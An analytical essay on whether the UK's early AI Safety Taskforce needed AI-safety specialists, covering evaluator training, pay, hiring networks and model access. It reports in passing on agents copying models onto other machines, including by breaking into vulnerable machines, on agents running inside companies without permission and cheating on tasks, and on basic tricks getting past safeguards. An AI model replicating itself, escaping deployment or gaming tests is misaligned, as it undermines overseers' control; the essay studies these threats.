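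AISI's results show how much a model's success at copying itself depends on the choice of task. In the summer of 2025, AISI found that the best models in the world struggled to copy themselves onto new machines. The year before, a weaker model had made a working copy of itself in nine out of ten trials in Shanghai, on what was clearly a much easier task.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested part of what the Fudan experiments had left out. In May 2026 it reported that agents broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working copies of a model there in up to 81 percent of attempts. The agent that reached 81 percent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but it too copied a stand-in, a Qwen model, rather than its own.

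The Fudan team had no trouble building a working agent, running it on many models and publishing the design of its scaffold. It was weaker at interpreting the result, and so was some of the press. An article headlined *AI can now replicate itself* reported that the milestone had experts terrified. A minister who read it would have needed an adviser who could explain what the experiment had left out. But the critics found what was missing mainly by comparing the experiment with ARC Evals' published definition, which doesn't require years in the field.

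### Hacking and biology

A tester in 2023 could start from existing threat models for hacking and methods from biodefence. In 2011 analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin divided a computer intrusion into seven stages, from studying the target to acting inside its network. Security teams used this "kill chain" to decide where to stop an attacker. In 2018 the US National Academies published a biodefence framework for judging which uses of synthetic biology were most worrying. Its criteria included how easy a technique was to use, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and what defenders could do.

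These threat models were not about chatbots, so somebody still had to work out which steps a language model might make easier. But the security and biodefence firms the Taskforce hired already knew what the steps were.

Autonomous replication had no comparable tradition. In April 2025 OpenAI listed it among the risks for which it was still developing threat models and advanced tests, while it already tracked risks from hacking and biology. This suggests that the threat model was still unsettled two years after the tests of GPT-4. The evidence is weak, though, because the same list included nuclear risks, for which governments have had threat models since the 1940s. OpenAI may have listed a risk for reasons other than a lack of earlier work.

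Security specialists also knew more about replication than this contrast suggests. Commenting on the Palisade study in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a security expert named O'Reilly pointed out that malicious software has been copying itself for decades. The people who fight it know how it spreads and hides. But in 2023 they had no reason to think that a program might work out for itself how to do this. The safety community had spent years on that idea, though it knew less about the practical steps. Barnes admitted that her team struggled to work with hacking tasks that none of its members understood.

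A later example shows that someone from security could do threat modelling for autonomy. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, which models how a rogue agent might replicate, was written by someone from cybersecurity with no formal education in AI safety. The writer expected people with deeper technical knowledge of AI to find gaps in it. The writer could also start from an idea that others had already published, so the example doesn't show that a security specialist would have come up with the question in 2023.

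### Was the question the scarce part?

Defenders of the scarcity claim can grant that outsiders were good at building agents and still argue that somebody had to see that replication was worth testing. On this view, a government staffed only by capable engineers would have measured very well but chosen the wrong things to measure.

The obvious objection is that a civil servant could have learned what to ask in an afternoon, because the questions had already been published. ARC Evals publicly described its tests in March 2023, three months before Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce. Its web page defined autonomous replication in one sentence and outlined how to test for it. Academics picked this up quickly. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey from that October, describes the 12 tasks and the reasoning behind them, and Pan and colleagues cite the same report as one source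 of their definition.

In its summer report, ARC Evals withheld the transcripts, the details of the agents and much of what the team had observed, as *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* notes. A newcomer reading the report would have learned what to test for but not seen how GPT-4 had failed. However, ARC Evals was one of the Taskforce's partners and could have told Taskforce staff directly.

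The counterargument is that hardly anyone else took the question seriously in 2023, even if they had read it. The October survey describes the evaluation of agents as a field in its infancy, and the project it describes for replication is ARC Evals. In May 2023, a paper led by DeepMind's Toby Shevlane included a model's ability to spread itself in a list of dangerous capabilities. This was hardly an independent discovery, since his co-authors included Paul Christiano, who advised ARC Evals, and Jade Leung, who later joined AISI. The Fudan experiment came 21 months after the first account of the GPT-4 tests.

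This delay is weaker evidence of a lack of interest than it seems. An academic team without early access needed a model it could download, run as an agent and copy, and few models in 2023 would have been useful. Pan and colleagues estimate that the models they tested may have gained the ability to copy themselves around June 2024. If so, they published within about six months of the experiment becoming possible. A lack of models worth testing probably explains some of the earlier silence, though a lack of interest may also have contributed.

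The fact that the safety community was asking the question therefore justifies a small number of recruits at most. Somebody at the Taskforce had to believe that the threat deserved money and staff while most experts were working on other things. That could have been one senior person, or a chair who listened to ARC Evals. This didn't justify filling the engineering posts from the same community. A government also needed people who could tell when the question had gone out of date, which is harder to learn from published work.

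### Was it the right threat?

Expertise in modelling threats from autonomous AI is worth less if the threat model is wrong, and many people doubt it. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks than about an AI going out of control by itself. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes separated her concern, models that might try to seize power on their own, from the danger of models that help people do harm. If the Taskforce had hired only people who shared her focus, it would have taken on the AI safety community's priorities along with its skills.

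METR's tests, however, don't depend on a model having goals of its own. Its protocol also covers a person who steals a model and sets it to work on something destructive. Convenience was part of the case for testing replication in 2023. If a model could not complete even the basic steps, ARC Evals could argue that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, whatever its goals or its user's. For GPT-4, this reassurance took little effort to get and was probably correct.

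A model's failure on replication tests became less reassuring as AI companies gave agents more of their own work. An agent inside an AI company already runs on the company's computers and may be close to its own weights, so it doesn't need to earn money or rent a server to do damage. A model could fail every replication test and still be able to sabotage research or take computing power for its own use.

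METR saw part of this early. In March 2024 it wrote that AI systems doing AI research on their own might be an even greater concern than systems that pay for their own processors. By late 2025 it was treating sabotage inside AI companies as a separate route to disaster, though it said the limits of that threat were hard to define. In 2026 it published a study of "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside a company without its permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that agents might do this because training rewards them for solving problems by whatever means they can find. METR had seen them cheat flagrantly on its hardest tasks.

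This history arguably favours the specialists, since the people who posed the first question were also among those who found its limits. But each version of the threat depended on facts that other professions knew better, such as how banks detect fraud or how companies control access to their own machines. The threat also changed quickly. Someone the government hired in 2023 for knowing how a model might survive on a rented server would, by 2026, have been studying how AI companies supervise agents on the companies' own servers.

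## How long would a competent engineer have needed?

An engineer who joined the Frontier AI Taskforce without knowing how to test a model would have had three dates to prepare for. The Taskforce counted 11 weeks of work by 7 September 2023, so it began in late June, about 19 weeks before the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November. In early February 2024, about 33 weeks after the start, Hogarth announced that the new institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release. In May, about 48 weeks after the start, the AI Security Institute published its first technical results alongside *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

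The work for the first deadline, the summit, required the least skill. The Frontier AI Taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, even if a better tester would have got more out of it. Testing an unreleased model is harder, because the tester may have to report that the model can't do something, and that report is wrong if the tester failed to elicit an ability the model has.

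The AI Safety Institute still had gaps when its testing began. In mid-January 2024 it was advertising for people to lead its work on hacking, safeguards and loss of control, and the last job included work on autonomous replication. Somebody may already have been doing these jobs, since a public advert can be a formality. Irving, its best-known recruit from the safety community, didn't start until April. He recalls on the institute's website that evaluations already made up most of its technical work by then. The institute therefore started testing without him, though it had others from the same community.

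Nobody seems to have measured how long a newcomer took to become a competent evaluator in 2023. The evidence consists of job adverts, surveys of people on courses, the career histories of a few people, and the opinions of people who hire.

### What employers asked for

In late 2023 ARC Evals, the leading specialists, advertised for an engineer who needed no background in their subject. *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus* lists strong coding, good communication and quick learning as essential. Basic knowledge of machine learning and the ability to think about AI alignment are only "nice to have", even though the job included improving the scaffolds that helped models finish ARC Evals' tasks. ARC Evals warned anyone hoping for difficult algorithms that most of the coding would be "pretty straightforward in some sense". However, the new engineer would have worked with experienced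 evaluators, so the advert doesn't show that a team made up only of such engineers would have managed.

Testing whether models could do AI research required more experience. For this work, METR advertised for an *ML Research Engineer/Scientist* with significant experience in machine-learning research, such as a major role in a publication or some part in training a large model. In 2024 METR called the lack of such people the main bottleneck for these tests. The shortage was real, but METR didn't ask for a background in AI safety, and many people with the research experience worked at AI companies on other things.

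The early adverts from Britain's AI Safety Institute were similar. Its *Senior Research Engineer* advert asked for at least four years' experience and "excellent knowledge" of training, fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting, deploying "and/or" evaluating leading models. Somebody who had spent those years fine-tuning models for a bank could have applied. Its *Research Engineer* advert, for evaluation work, repeated the list but also asked for people prepared "to acquire any missing knowledge necessary to get the job done".

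In June 2024 the AI Safety Institute was hiring for its Autonomous Systems team, where experience of AI safety should have mattered most. The team worked on replication, self-improvement and deception, and designed its own tests from threat models. Yet the institute's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2024) asked engineers mainly for experience writing production code, typically at least ten years. It promised mentoring from a manager and did not list a background in safety even among its "nice-to-have" items.

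The AI Safety Institute's *Research Engineer* (2025) listed knowledge of evaluations and of safety research among its selection criteria. It was also open to junior applicants and listed the ability to learn through coaching. By then more people knew about evaluations and safety research, so the institute could ask for this knowledge. In a 2026 advert for its work on model transparency, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, training in technical AI safety counts in a scientist's favour but isn't required.

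Adverts record only what an employer asked for, and an employer with many good applicants may still choose the one who has spent three years thinking about AI risk. But if METR and AISI had believed the work required such a background, they would have had little reason to invite people without one to apply.

### Courses and changes of career

ARENA, a London programme that trains engineers for work on AI safety, added a week on evaluations to its course in September 2024. The week covers threat modelling, agents, scaffolds and AISI's Inspect software, which are close to the skills in dispute. ARENA asked participants how long they would have taken to learn the material alone, with its exercises but without its teachers. Their average guess was 1.6 weeks, compared with 3.7 weeks for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work inside. ARENA asked another group in early 2026,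 and the average for evaluations was again 1.6 weeks. That group's average confidence in evaluations rose from 4.5 out of 10 before the course to 7.9 afterwards.

All of this evidence is testimony from people who had just taken a course they enjoyed. ARENA did not give its graduates an unfamiliar model to test and have an experienced team try to beat their results. Confidence is also a poor guide to skill in this job, because a faulty test still produces a plausible score. ARENA is also selective. In 2024 it took 33 of about 350 applicants, and ten of the 33 had worked for more than four years as software engineers at top companies. Its selectivity matters less here, because a government could have been just as selective.

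The larger difficulty is that ARENA's exercises didn't exist in 2023. ARENA wrote them because it knew of no good teaching material on safety evaluations, and Inspect came out only in May 2024. Newcomers in the summer of 2023 would have had to work out much of this for themselves. Hobbhahn and Scheurer say in *An opinionated evals reading list* that a beginner can make a lot of progress by tinkering, but that other people's papers had saved Apollo many months of research. Newcomers in 2023 would have had fewer papers to learn from.

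A few careers give rough limits on the time needed. Allaire, the creator of Inspect, joined AISI in 2024, and Akin Gump's *The UK AI Safety Institute Launches New AI Safety Platform* (2024) dates the software's release to 10 May, so he released it less than 19 weeks after arriving. But he was hardly a typical recruit, since he had already worked on software for connecting R, a statistical language, to machine-learning systems, according to *Joseph J. Allaire*. Building an evaluator's tools also takes different skills from using them well.

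Jay Bailey took a more ordinary route. According to his *About Jay Bailey*, he worked as a software engineer for Amazon and for Service NSW, an Australian state agency, before moving into alignment. In 2022 he joined MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *Jay Bailey*, his programme ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, and he later evaluated frontier models at AISI. Thirteen weeks of training would fit the view that engineers could learn the work within months, but it is unclear how much of that time he spent on evaluations. He also learned from the safety community, so he is an example of what its members could teach.

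The history of ARC Evals may be the most useful comparison. In July 2022 the project consisted of Barnes and three or four contractors and interns. In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) offered $50 an hour to three to ten more people. They would play out scenarios in which a model tried to earn money and copy itself, and judge the actions it proposed. Computer skills would help, but someone without them could work with another contractor. Those who did well had a decent chance of a permanent job.

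ARC Evals published its first account of testing GPT-4 eight months after that advert, so anyone recruited through it who worked on those tests had been learning for eight months at most. Barnes had not published which contractors did what, and the tests were preliminary, but the world's most experienced team was evidently willing to rely on beginners. Enthusiasm for AI safety did not guarantee that a beginner would be useful. One person who was already moving into the field, and whom ARC Evals briefly paid to do this work, wrote that he had been too distracted by the wider implications to be much help.

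People who hire for AI safety organisations partly agree with the optimists. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that applicants don't need years of experience in the field, but do need a strong record elsewhere, the ability to work independently from the start and a serious concern about AI risk. BlueDot runs a course for people entering the field, so it has a reason to sound encouraging.

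MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Some were more cautious, saying that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. If so, a government that hired newcomers in August 2023 could not have known by November which of them it could trust to work alone. But the interviews covered AI safety research in general, and much of a government's testing is more routine. In early 2024 Apollo Research wrote that most of the progress on many evaluation projects came from finishing simple or moderately complex tasks quickly.

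### A simple calculation

Newcomers could have replaced specialists if they could be hired and trained within the time available. Suppose hiring takes 8 weeks and training takes 8, 16 or 26 weeks. These figures are assumptions, and nobody measured them at the time.

| Assumed learning time | Ready in | For the summit (week 19) | For pre-release testing (week 33) | For published results (week 48) |
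|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | Week 16 | 3 weeks early | 17 weeks early | 32 weeks early |
| 16 weeks | Week 24 | 5 weeks late | 9 weeks early | 24 weeks early |
| 26 weeks | Week 34 | 15 weeks late | 1 week late | 14 weeks early |

A newcomer who needed eight weeks would have been ready only three weeks before the summit, and that calculation doesn't count the time needed to do the work. METR later spent two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for each of the two models it tuned most, and three such weeks would have used up the whole margin. If hiring had taken 12 weeks instead of 8, the newcomer would have missed the summit by a week even without that work.

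Eight weeks is fast for hiring, though not unrealistic. In 2024 ARENA took just over eight weeks between opening applications and starting its course, and thought it had lost good people by rushing. ARC Evals' *General Expression of Interest* describes up to three work tests and one or two interviews, ideally followed by a trial of one to four weeks. Governments also run background checks, and Manifund's *Stipend to enable a US PhD student to move to the UK* mentions that these caused problems for a student who had been offered a temporary role at Hogarth's department. Secondments can be quicker, and the Taskforce used them for two people from the Collective Intelligence Project.

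The Taskforce tripled its research capacity, measured in years of experience, between 7 September and 30 October, so about two thirds of that experience arrived in the last eight weeks before the summit. A newcomer who joined then would have had less than eight weeks to learn anything. This is a reason to prefer specialists for the summit, although some of the new experience belonged to people like Leung, whose subject was governance.

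The calculation is also unfair to newcomers because it ignores the time it takes to hire specialists. If a specialist took 14 weeks to recruit and an ordinary engineer took 8, an engineer who then needed 16 weeks of training would be ready 10 weeks after the specialist, not 16. Hogarth called the Taskforce's researchers some of the hardest people in the world to hire, so a six-week difference in hiring time is plausible.

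The most realistic learning time depends on the skill. Eight weeks seems enough for a good engineer to learn to build a plain agent, read failed runs and fix obvious bugs, given ARC Evals' advert and the short time ARENA's participants thought they needed. Building a strong agent without a teacher might have taken closer to 26 weeks. The Princeton group took about six months to get from SWE-bench to SWE-agent, though it was also inventing a method. Learning to forecast how much more a model could do with better elicitation may take longer still, but the evidence above includes no estimate of how long.

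By May 2024 AISI's agents were among the top three entries on GAIA, so its mixed team, which included experienced recruits, had become good at building agents in less than a year. That is somewhat reassuring about the later deadlines, but it doesn't show what a team of newcomers would have done by November.

### How many specialists does a team need?

A few people who already know the work can teach the rest, so newcomers learn faster and a government has to find fewer specialists. ARC Evals planned to grow this way. Its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, advertised for someone to recruit and supervise contractors and to set up "training, mentoring or pairing" for them. One task the contractors practised was finding the best open-source language model and installing it on a new server, much like a task ARC Evals later gave to GPT-4. AISI's adverts also offered coaching, and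 in *Reflections on AISI* Irving recommends the institute to people early in their careers partly because research leaders mentor them.

If each specialist can train three newcomers at a time, a team of 23, the size of AISI's in February 2024, would need six specialists for its 17 newcomers. It would need eight specialists if each could train only two newcomers, and four if each could train five. These ratios are also assumptions, but they suggest that specialists could have made up between a sixth and a third of the team. Some of them could have been on loan from a partner such as ARC Evals.

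The main objection to this arrangement comes from interviews by MATS Research. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work falls, so an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its seniors. Many AI safety organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision. The interviews describe the field in 2025, when it had many more experienced people than the Taskforce could draw on in its first summer.

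Teaching also takes specialists away from testing. If each newcomer needs one day of a specialist's week, a specialist with three newcomers has two days left for testing. With 19 weeks to prepare for the summit, it might have been better for the specialists to do most of the work and teach afterwards. With 33 weeks, the newcomers would probably have done enough work by February to make up for the time specialists spent teaching them in the autumn. The training argument is therefore weakest for the summit, when the Taskforce was also most pressed for time.

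### What would a delay have cost?

If a team of newcomers had been three to six months late for the summit, its demonstrations would have been ready between February and May 2024. The summit opened with the Taskforce's demonstrations. Hogarth later credited the summit with nine leading AI companies' agreement to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and with ministers' decision to make the Taskforce permanent as AISI.

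The demonstrations probably had little to do with the creation of the institute, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. They may have helped persuade the companies, but several had already promised the Taskforce early access in June. The Taskforce's partners could also have supplied some demonstrations without it. A late team would have embarrassed the government, which had told the world to expect the best presentation of AI risks by any government so far, but the summit would probably have produced much the same agreements.

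A delay to pre-release testing could have mattered more. The Taskforce expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. If AISI had started testing three months late, in May, it would have missed most of what remained of that period, and if it had started six months late, it would have missed all of it. With either delay, it would also have missed the one model it had tested before release by that spring's Budget. But companies often wait some months between training a model and releasing it, so a team that was three months late might still have tested several of these models before release.

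With hindsight, it looks as though waiting for an engineer to learn the work would have done little harm. The institute's tests of public models in April 2024 found that some could provide knowledge with harmful as well as beneficial uses, and that even basic tricks could get past their safeguards. The models struggled in other areas, and the headline results gave no sign of an emergency. ARC Evals and the companies were also running their own tests, so the models would still have been tested.

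But a government in 2023 could not know that the next models would be no more dangerous than this. If one of them could have given serious help with a biological weapon, and its developer's tests had missed it, three months would have been a long time to wait for a second set of tests. That possibility justified paying for some people who could start at once. It is a weaker reason to fill all 23 posts with them, because a few specialists could have checked the most worrying model while the other recruits were still learning.

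## Was the shortage one of skill, or of pay, access and willingness?

The Taskforce hired many of its first researchers from the safety community. That could be because nobody else had the skill, or because plenty of engineers had it but few outside the community wanted the job or heard about it in time.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people could test models equally well, and 100 of them belong to the safety community. At the salary on offer, 30 percent of the community's members would work for the government, compared with 2 percent of the others. 80 percent of the community hear about the job, compared with 20 percent of the others.

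| | Safety community | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Could do the work | 100 | 900 |
| Would also accept the salary | 30 | 18 |
| Would also hear about the job in time | 24 | about 4 |

If the AI safety community had a tenth of the skilled people but supplied about 87 percent of the available recruits, someone who saw only the resulting team might conclude that hardly anyone else had the skill. Nobody knows the real percentages, but there is some evidence about pay, willingness and networks.

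### What the government paid

AISI's first adverts, in November 2023, offered between £85,000 and £135,000 a year. The Stack, a technology news site, compared this with about £39,000 for the average civil servant in London, and with a 2018 report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million. The million-dollar figure was a star researcher's pay, so most people who left a company gave up less, but the gap was still large for anyone a leading company wanted to keep.

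The government could offer this much only by adding to its normal pay scales. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) lists a base salary of £35,720 to £68,770 and a special allowance of £29,280 to £66,230. The allowance is nearly half of the total at both ends of the range.

Hogarth said his recruits were some of the hardest people in the world to hire because of the "huge wave of attention and money" going into AI. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said that persuading leading researchers to join had been its hardest challenge, and blamed the pay, prestige and chance to learn that companies offered. Neither gave a shortage of people who knew how to test models as a reason. Companies were bidding mainly for people who could build better models, and the government had to pay for that skill whether or not its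 tests required it.

If the opposing claim is right and any competent machine-learning engineer could have learned the work, pay explains much less of the shortage. Most of these engineers did not have an offer from OpenAI, and £85,000 to £135,000 was probably a good salary for many of them in Britain. If they stayed away, it was more likely because they had not heard about the job, did not find it interesting, or did not seem to be the kind of people the Taskforce wanted.

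The government could also have afforded to pay more. The Taskforce had £100 million, and AISI had 23 technical researchers by February 2024. Giving each of them another £100,000 would have cost £2.3 million a year. Even $1 million each would have cost about £18 million a year, although the £100 million also had to cover computing and last for more than a year. For a team of that size, the limit on pay was what civil service rules allowed and ministers would accept. The government could not have matched a whole company's spending. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* quotes a proposal for a state AI laboratory that put DeepMind's budget at about £1 billion a year, mostly for salaries and computing.

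Pay was still a problem in 2026. The AI Safety Institute, by then renamed, was making most of its offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range was only 7 percent higher than in the first adverts. It was also advertising for someone to work on pay, to help it recruit and keep "globally scarce talent". Training newcomers doesn't solve this problem, because companies can offer them more too once they have learned the work.

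### Who would accept less?

"We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the Taskforce wrote in the same report. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that it advertised for a senior research engineer who cared a great deal about how their work would affect society, including in the long run. People who had already chosen their careers because of the dangers of AI were obvious candidates.

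Jade Leung is the clearest case of someone accepting lower pay. She took "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI in October 2023, according to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Jade Leung*. She stayed in public service and became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records.

However, Leung's stated reason was that a public body should make decisions about AI, not the companies developing it. Many people who have never worried about a machine escaping human control would agree. Rumman Chowdhury, who joined the Taskforce the same autumn, may have been one of them. She had led Twitter's team on the ethics and transparency of machine learning, a different tradition from the safety community's. So people were willing to join for more than one reason, and the Taskforce could have appealed to others who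 cared about public service, national security or fairness.

Some recruits may not have taken a pay cut. Nitarshan Rajkumar had paused a PhD, and doctoral students are rarely well paid. Yarin Gal, whom the Taskforce appointed as research director, kept his post at Oxford. Belief in the mission may still have attracted them, but it did not have to make up for losing a company salary.

To measure how much belief mattered, we would need to know how many equally good candidates turned the government down, and what they thought about AI risk. Nobody seems to have published this. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, gives some idea of how many people such beliefs can attract. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships that year, although many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Most of those finishing are junior. The review finds that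 employers hiring senior managers mostly have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced people with little commitment. If the same was true of engineers in 2023, when the field was much smaller, the government's problem was partly that the people with the most relevant experience didn't want to move.

### Who heard about the job?

Hogarth publicly asked for help as soon as he became chair in June 2023, inviting any "AI specialist or safety researcher" to get in touch and writing that he had £100 million to spend on AI safety. Anyone could fill in the form, but Hogarth was known for a Financial Times article that called for slowing the race to "God-like" AI, and readers who agreed with it were the most likely to be following him. Somebody with no connection to the Taskforce soon posted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *UK Foundation Model Task Force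 expression of interest*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible on the basis of evidence, and many of its members worry about AI. Engineers at banks had no comparable forum where a stranger would have posted the link.

Hogarth also knew the industry as an investor. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), he agreed to sell his holdings in companies building large models or tools for making them safe. He would therefore have known some people in the field before he hired anyone.

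The Frontier AI Taskforce seems to have made its early appointments through networks of contacts, and not only the safety community's. According to the Taskforce, Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board, and its first partners included ARC Evals, which was part of a nonprofit he had co-founded. But ARC Evals would have been an obvious choice even for a chair who had never met Christiano, because no other group was known to have tested a leading model for autonomous replication. The board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a senior family doctor.

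AISI later got permission to fill some posts without the civil service's usual open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI hire a small number of people for certain kinds of role, on conditions that included technical and behavioural interviews, and later raised the number.

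Such exceptions make it easier to hire acquaintances, but they don't show that anyone did. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UX Engineer* is marked "Temporary (not fair and open)", yet it was a public advert that encouraged generalists to apply and did not require experience of machine-learning research. The government argued to the Commission that the skills "could not be found across government", which is a reason to hire from outside the civil service, but not from the safety community in particular.

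This evidence is all circumstantial. A list of how each of the first recruits heard about the job would settle the question, but there doesn't seem to be one. The network explanation is most plausible for the first 11 weeks, when Hogarth was hiring very quickly and people he or his advisers could vouch for would have been the quickest to check.

### What companies had to provide

An evaluator also depends on the company that made the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They combine the first two into three levels:

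| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information from the company |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending inputs and reading outputs | The model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards |
| AL2 | Limited access to its internals, and training it on the evaluator's own data | How the company ran its own tests |
| AL3 | Full access to its internal workings | Complete test reports and transcripts |

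Even at the lowest level of access, an evaluator may get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This avoids a common problem in testing, where a model refuses a task it could do and is counted as failing.

Deeper access to a model can partly substitute for a tester's skill. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question 2 percent of the time. A tester who can only read outputs has a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of never seeing that answer in 100 tries. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can find the 2 percent with a single query. Charnock and colleagues point out that results from the lowest level of access depend heavily on the evaluator's elicitation techniques. So a government with poor access needs better evaluators than one with good access.

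In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, it was not yet clear what that meant in practice. By September the Taskforce was calling it "deep model access". The government asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. Some researchers worried that a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers still had far less access than the companies' own researchers.

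Sunak got the original promise from the three chief executives in May, before Hogarth had become chair, so it did not come from personal trust. But people who knew the companies might have helped with the details. Someone who had worked at OpenAI could have warned officials that no company would hand over its weights, and saved them a few strained weeks. Members of the safety community may also have found it easier to talk to the companies' own safety teams, who belonged to the same community. This is plausible, but no company has said publicly that it gave the government better access because of whom the government had hired.

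Later events suggest that trust had limits. By January 2025 AISI had well-known recruits from OpenAI and DeepMind and had tested 16 models, but TIME could confirm pre-launch testing of only three leading ones: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 Anthropic gave AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less time than AISI usually needed to run its automated tests and check the results. Under the EU's code of practice for such models, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. More skilled staff could have made better use of the few days Anthropic allowed, but they could not have fitted in several weeks of tests.

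### The Christiano appointment

The United States recruited from the same community and reportedly met resistance. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign if Christiano got a senior job at its AI Safety Institute. They feared that the institute would be less objective because of his links to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to humanity's distant future. One source also said the agency had rushed him through the hiring process.

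The evidence for this was thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources, and did not say how many employees had threatened to leave or whether its sources worked at NIST. Neither Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo nor Christiano had replied to its questions. In April, Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* excerpted an Ars Technica article that called the objections rumours and VentureBeat's report controversial.

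The official statements confirm Christiano's appointment but don't settle whether staff objected. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from 16 April, Raimondo described him and four other appointees as "the best in their fields". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, was "very pleased to welcome these talented experts". Neither mentioned objections, but officials would be unlikely to mention a staff dispute in a press release. Some employees were probably unhappy, but there is no good evidence of a revolt, and nobody seems to have reported a resignation over the appointment since.

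Even if the report was accurate, the objection was to Christiano's beliefs and the speed of his hiring, not his skill. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. That is generous if he meant knowledge of weapons, which were not Christiano's field. But according to the full press release, Christiano's job was to design and run tests of AI models. Kaushik also sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement and now had to test for hypothetical dangers. If several of them had left, the institute would have lost several people who understood measurement by hiring one who understood AI models.

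The institute was short of money as well. In written answers to Congress, NIST (2024) said it had requested $50 million partly because it needed to recruit AI experts while companies and other governments were investing billions. In August 2024, four months after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI, so his standing may have helped. But Britain had secured a similar promise the year before without him, and the companies had other reasons to cooperate with their own government.

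### A team without the safety community

In the invented example, if nobody from the safety community had applied to the Taskforce, that would leave about four willing and able people who hear about the job. If the government advertises enough to reach all 900 of the others, it gets 18, still short of the 23 that AISI had in February 2024. If it instead pays enough to raise the share who accept from 2 to 5 percent, it gets nine. If it does both, it gets 45 and can choose among them.

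The result depends heavily on the share of outsiders who would have accepted the original salary. If it was 4 percent rather than 2, wider advertising alone would have produced 36 candidates. In that case, networks explain most of the hiring, and the government could have recruited an equally good team by paying for some adverts and taking a few more weeks. That delay would have mattered before the summit, but much less afterwards.

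If hardly anyone outside the AI safety community would have joined at any salary the government could justify, the community's recruits mattered even though others could have learned the work. An engineer who could learn evaluation in eight weeks doesn't help a government if they stay at their company. But in that case the recruits contributed partly by being willing to join, and a willing security specialist or statistician with a few weeks' training might have contributed as much.

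The evidence that willingness mattered is strongest for people who left the companies, because they had the most to lose by moving. It is weaker for academics and students. The government may not have reached enough ordinary engineers. Higher pay would also have taken time to arrange, since the Taskforce was subject to the Treasury's usual spending controls.

To get earlier access to the models, the government had to persuade the companies or pass a law, since neither money nor advertising would have secured it. The companies would have refused to share the weights with a team from any background, and any team would have needed someone who knew the companies well enough to ask for something they might grant. Former company employees were the obvious candidates, whether or not they had worked on safety.

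## Does the present shortage of AI auditors support the scarcity claim?

Three years after the Taskforce began hiring, people are again saying there are too few evaluators. This time much of the demand comes from the AI companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026, companies are to monitor the risks of their models, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to check that the controls work. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

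Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list five state laws on independent evaluation that have passed. Only the Illinois law requires companies to be evaluated. From 2028, large developers there will need an annual audit by people who are competent and financially independent of the leading companies.

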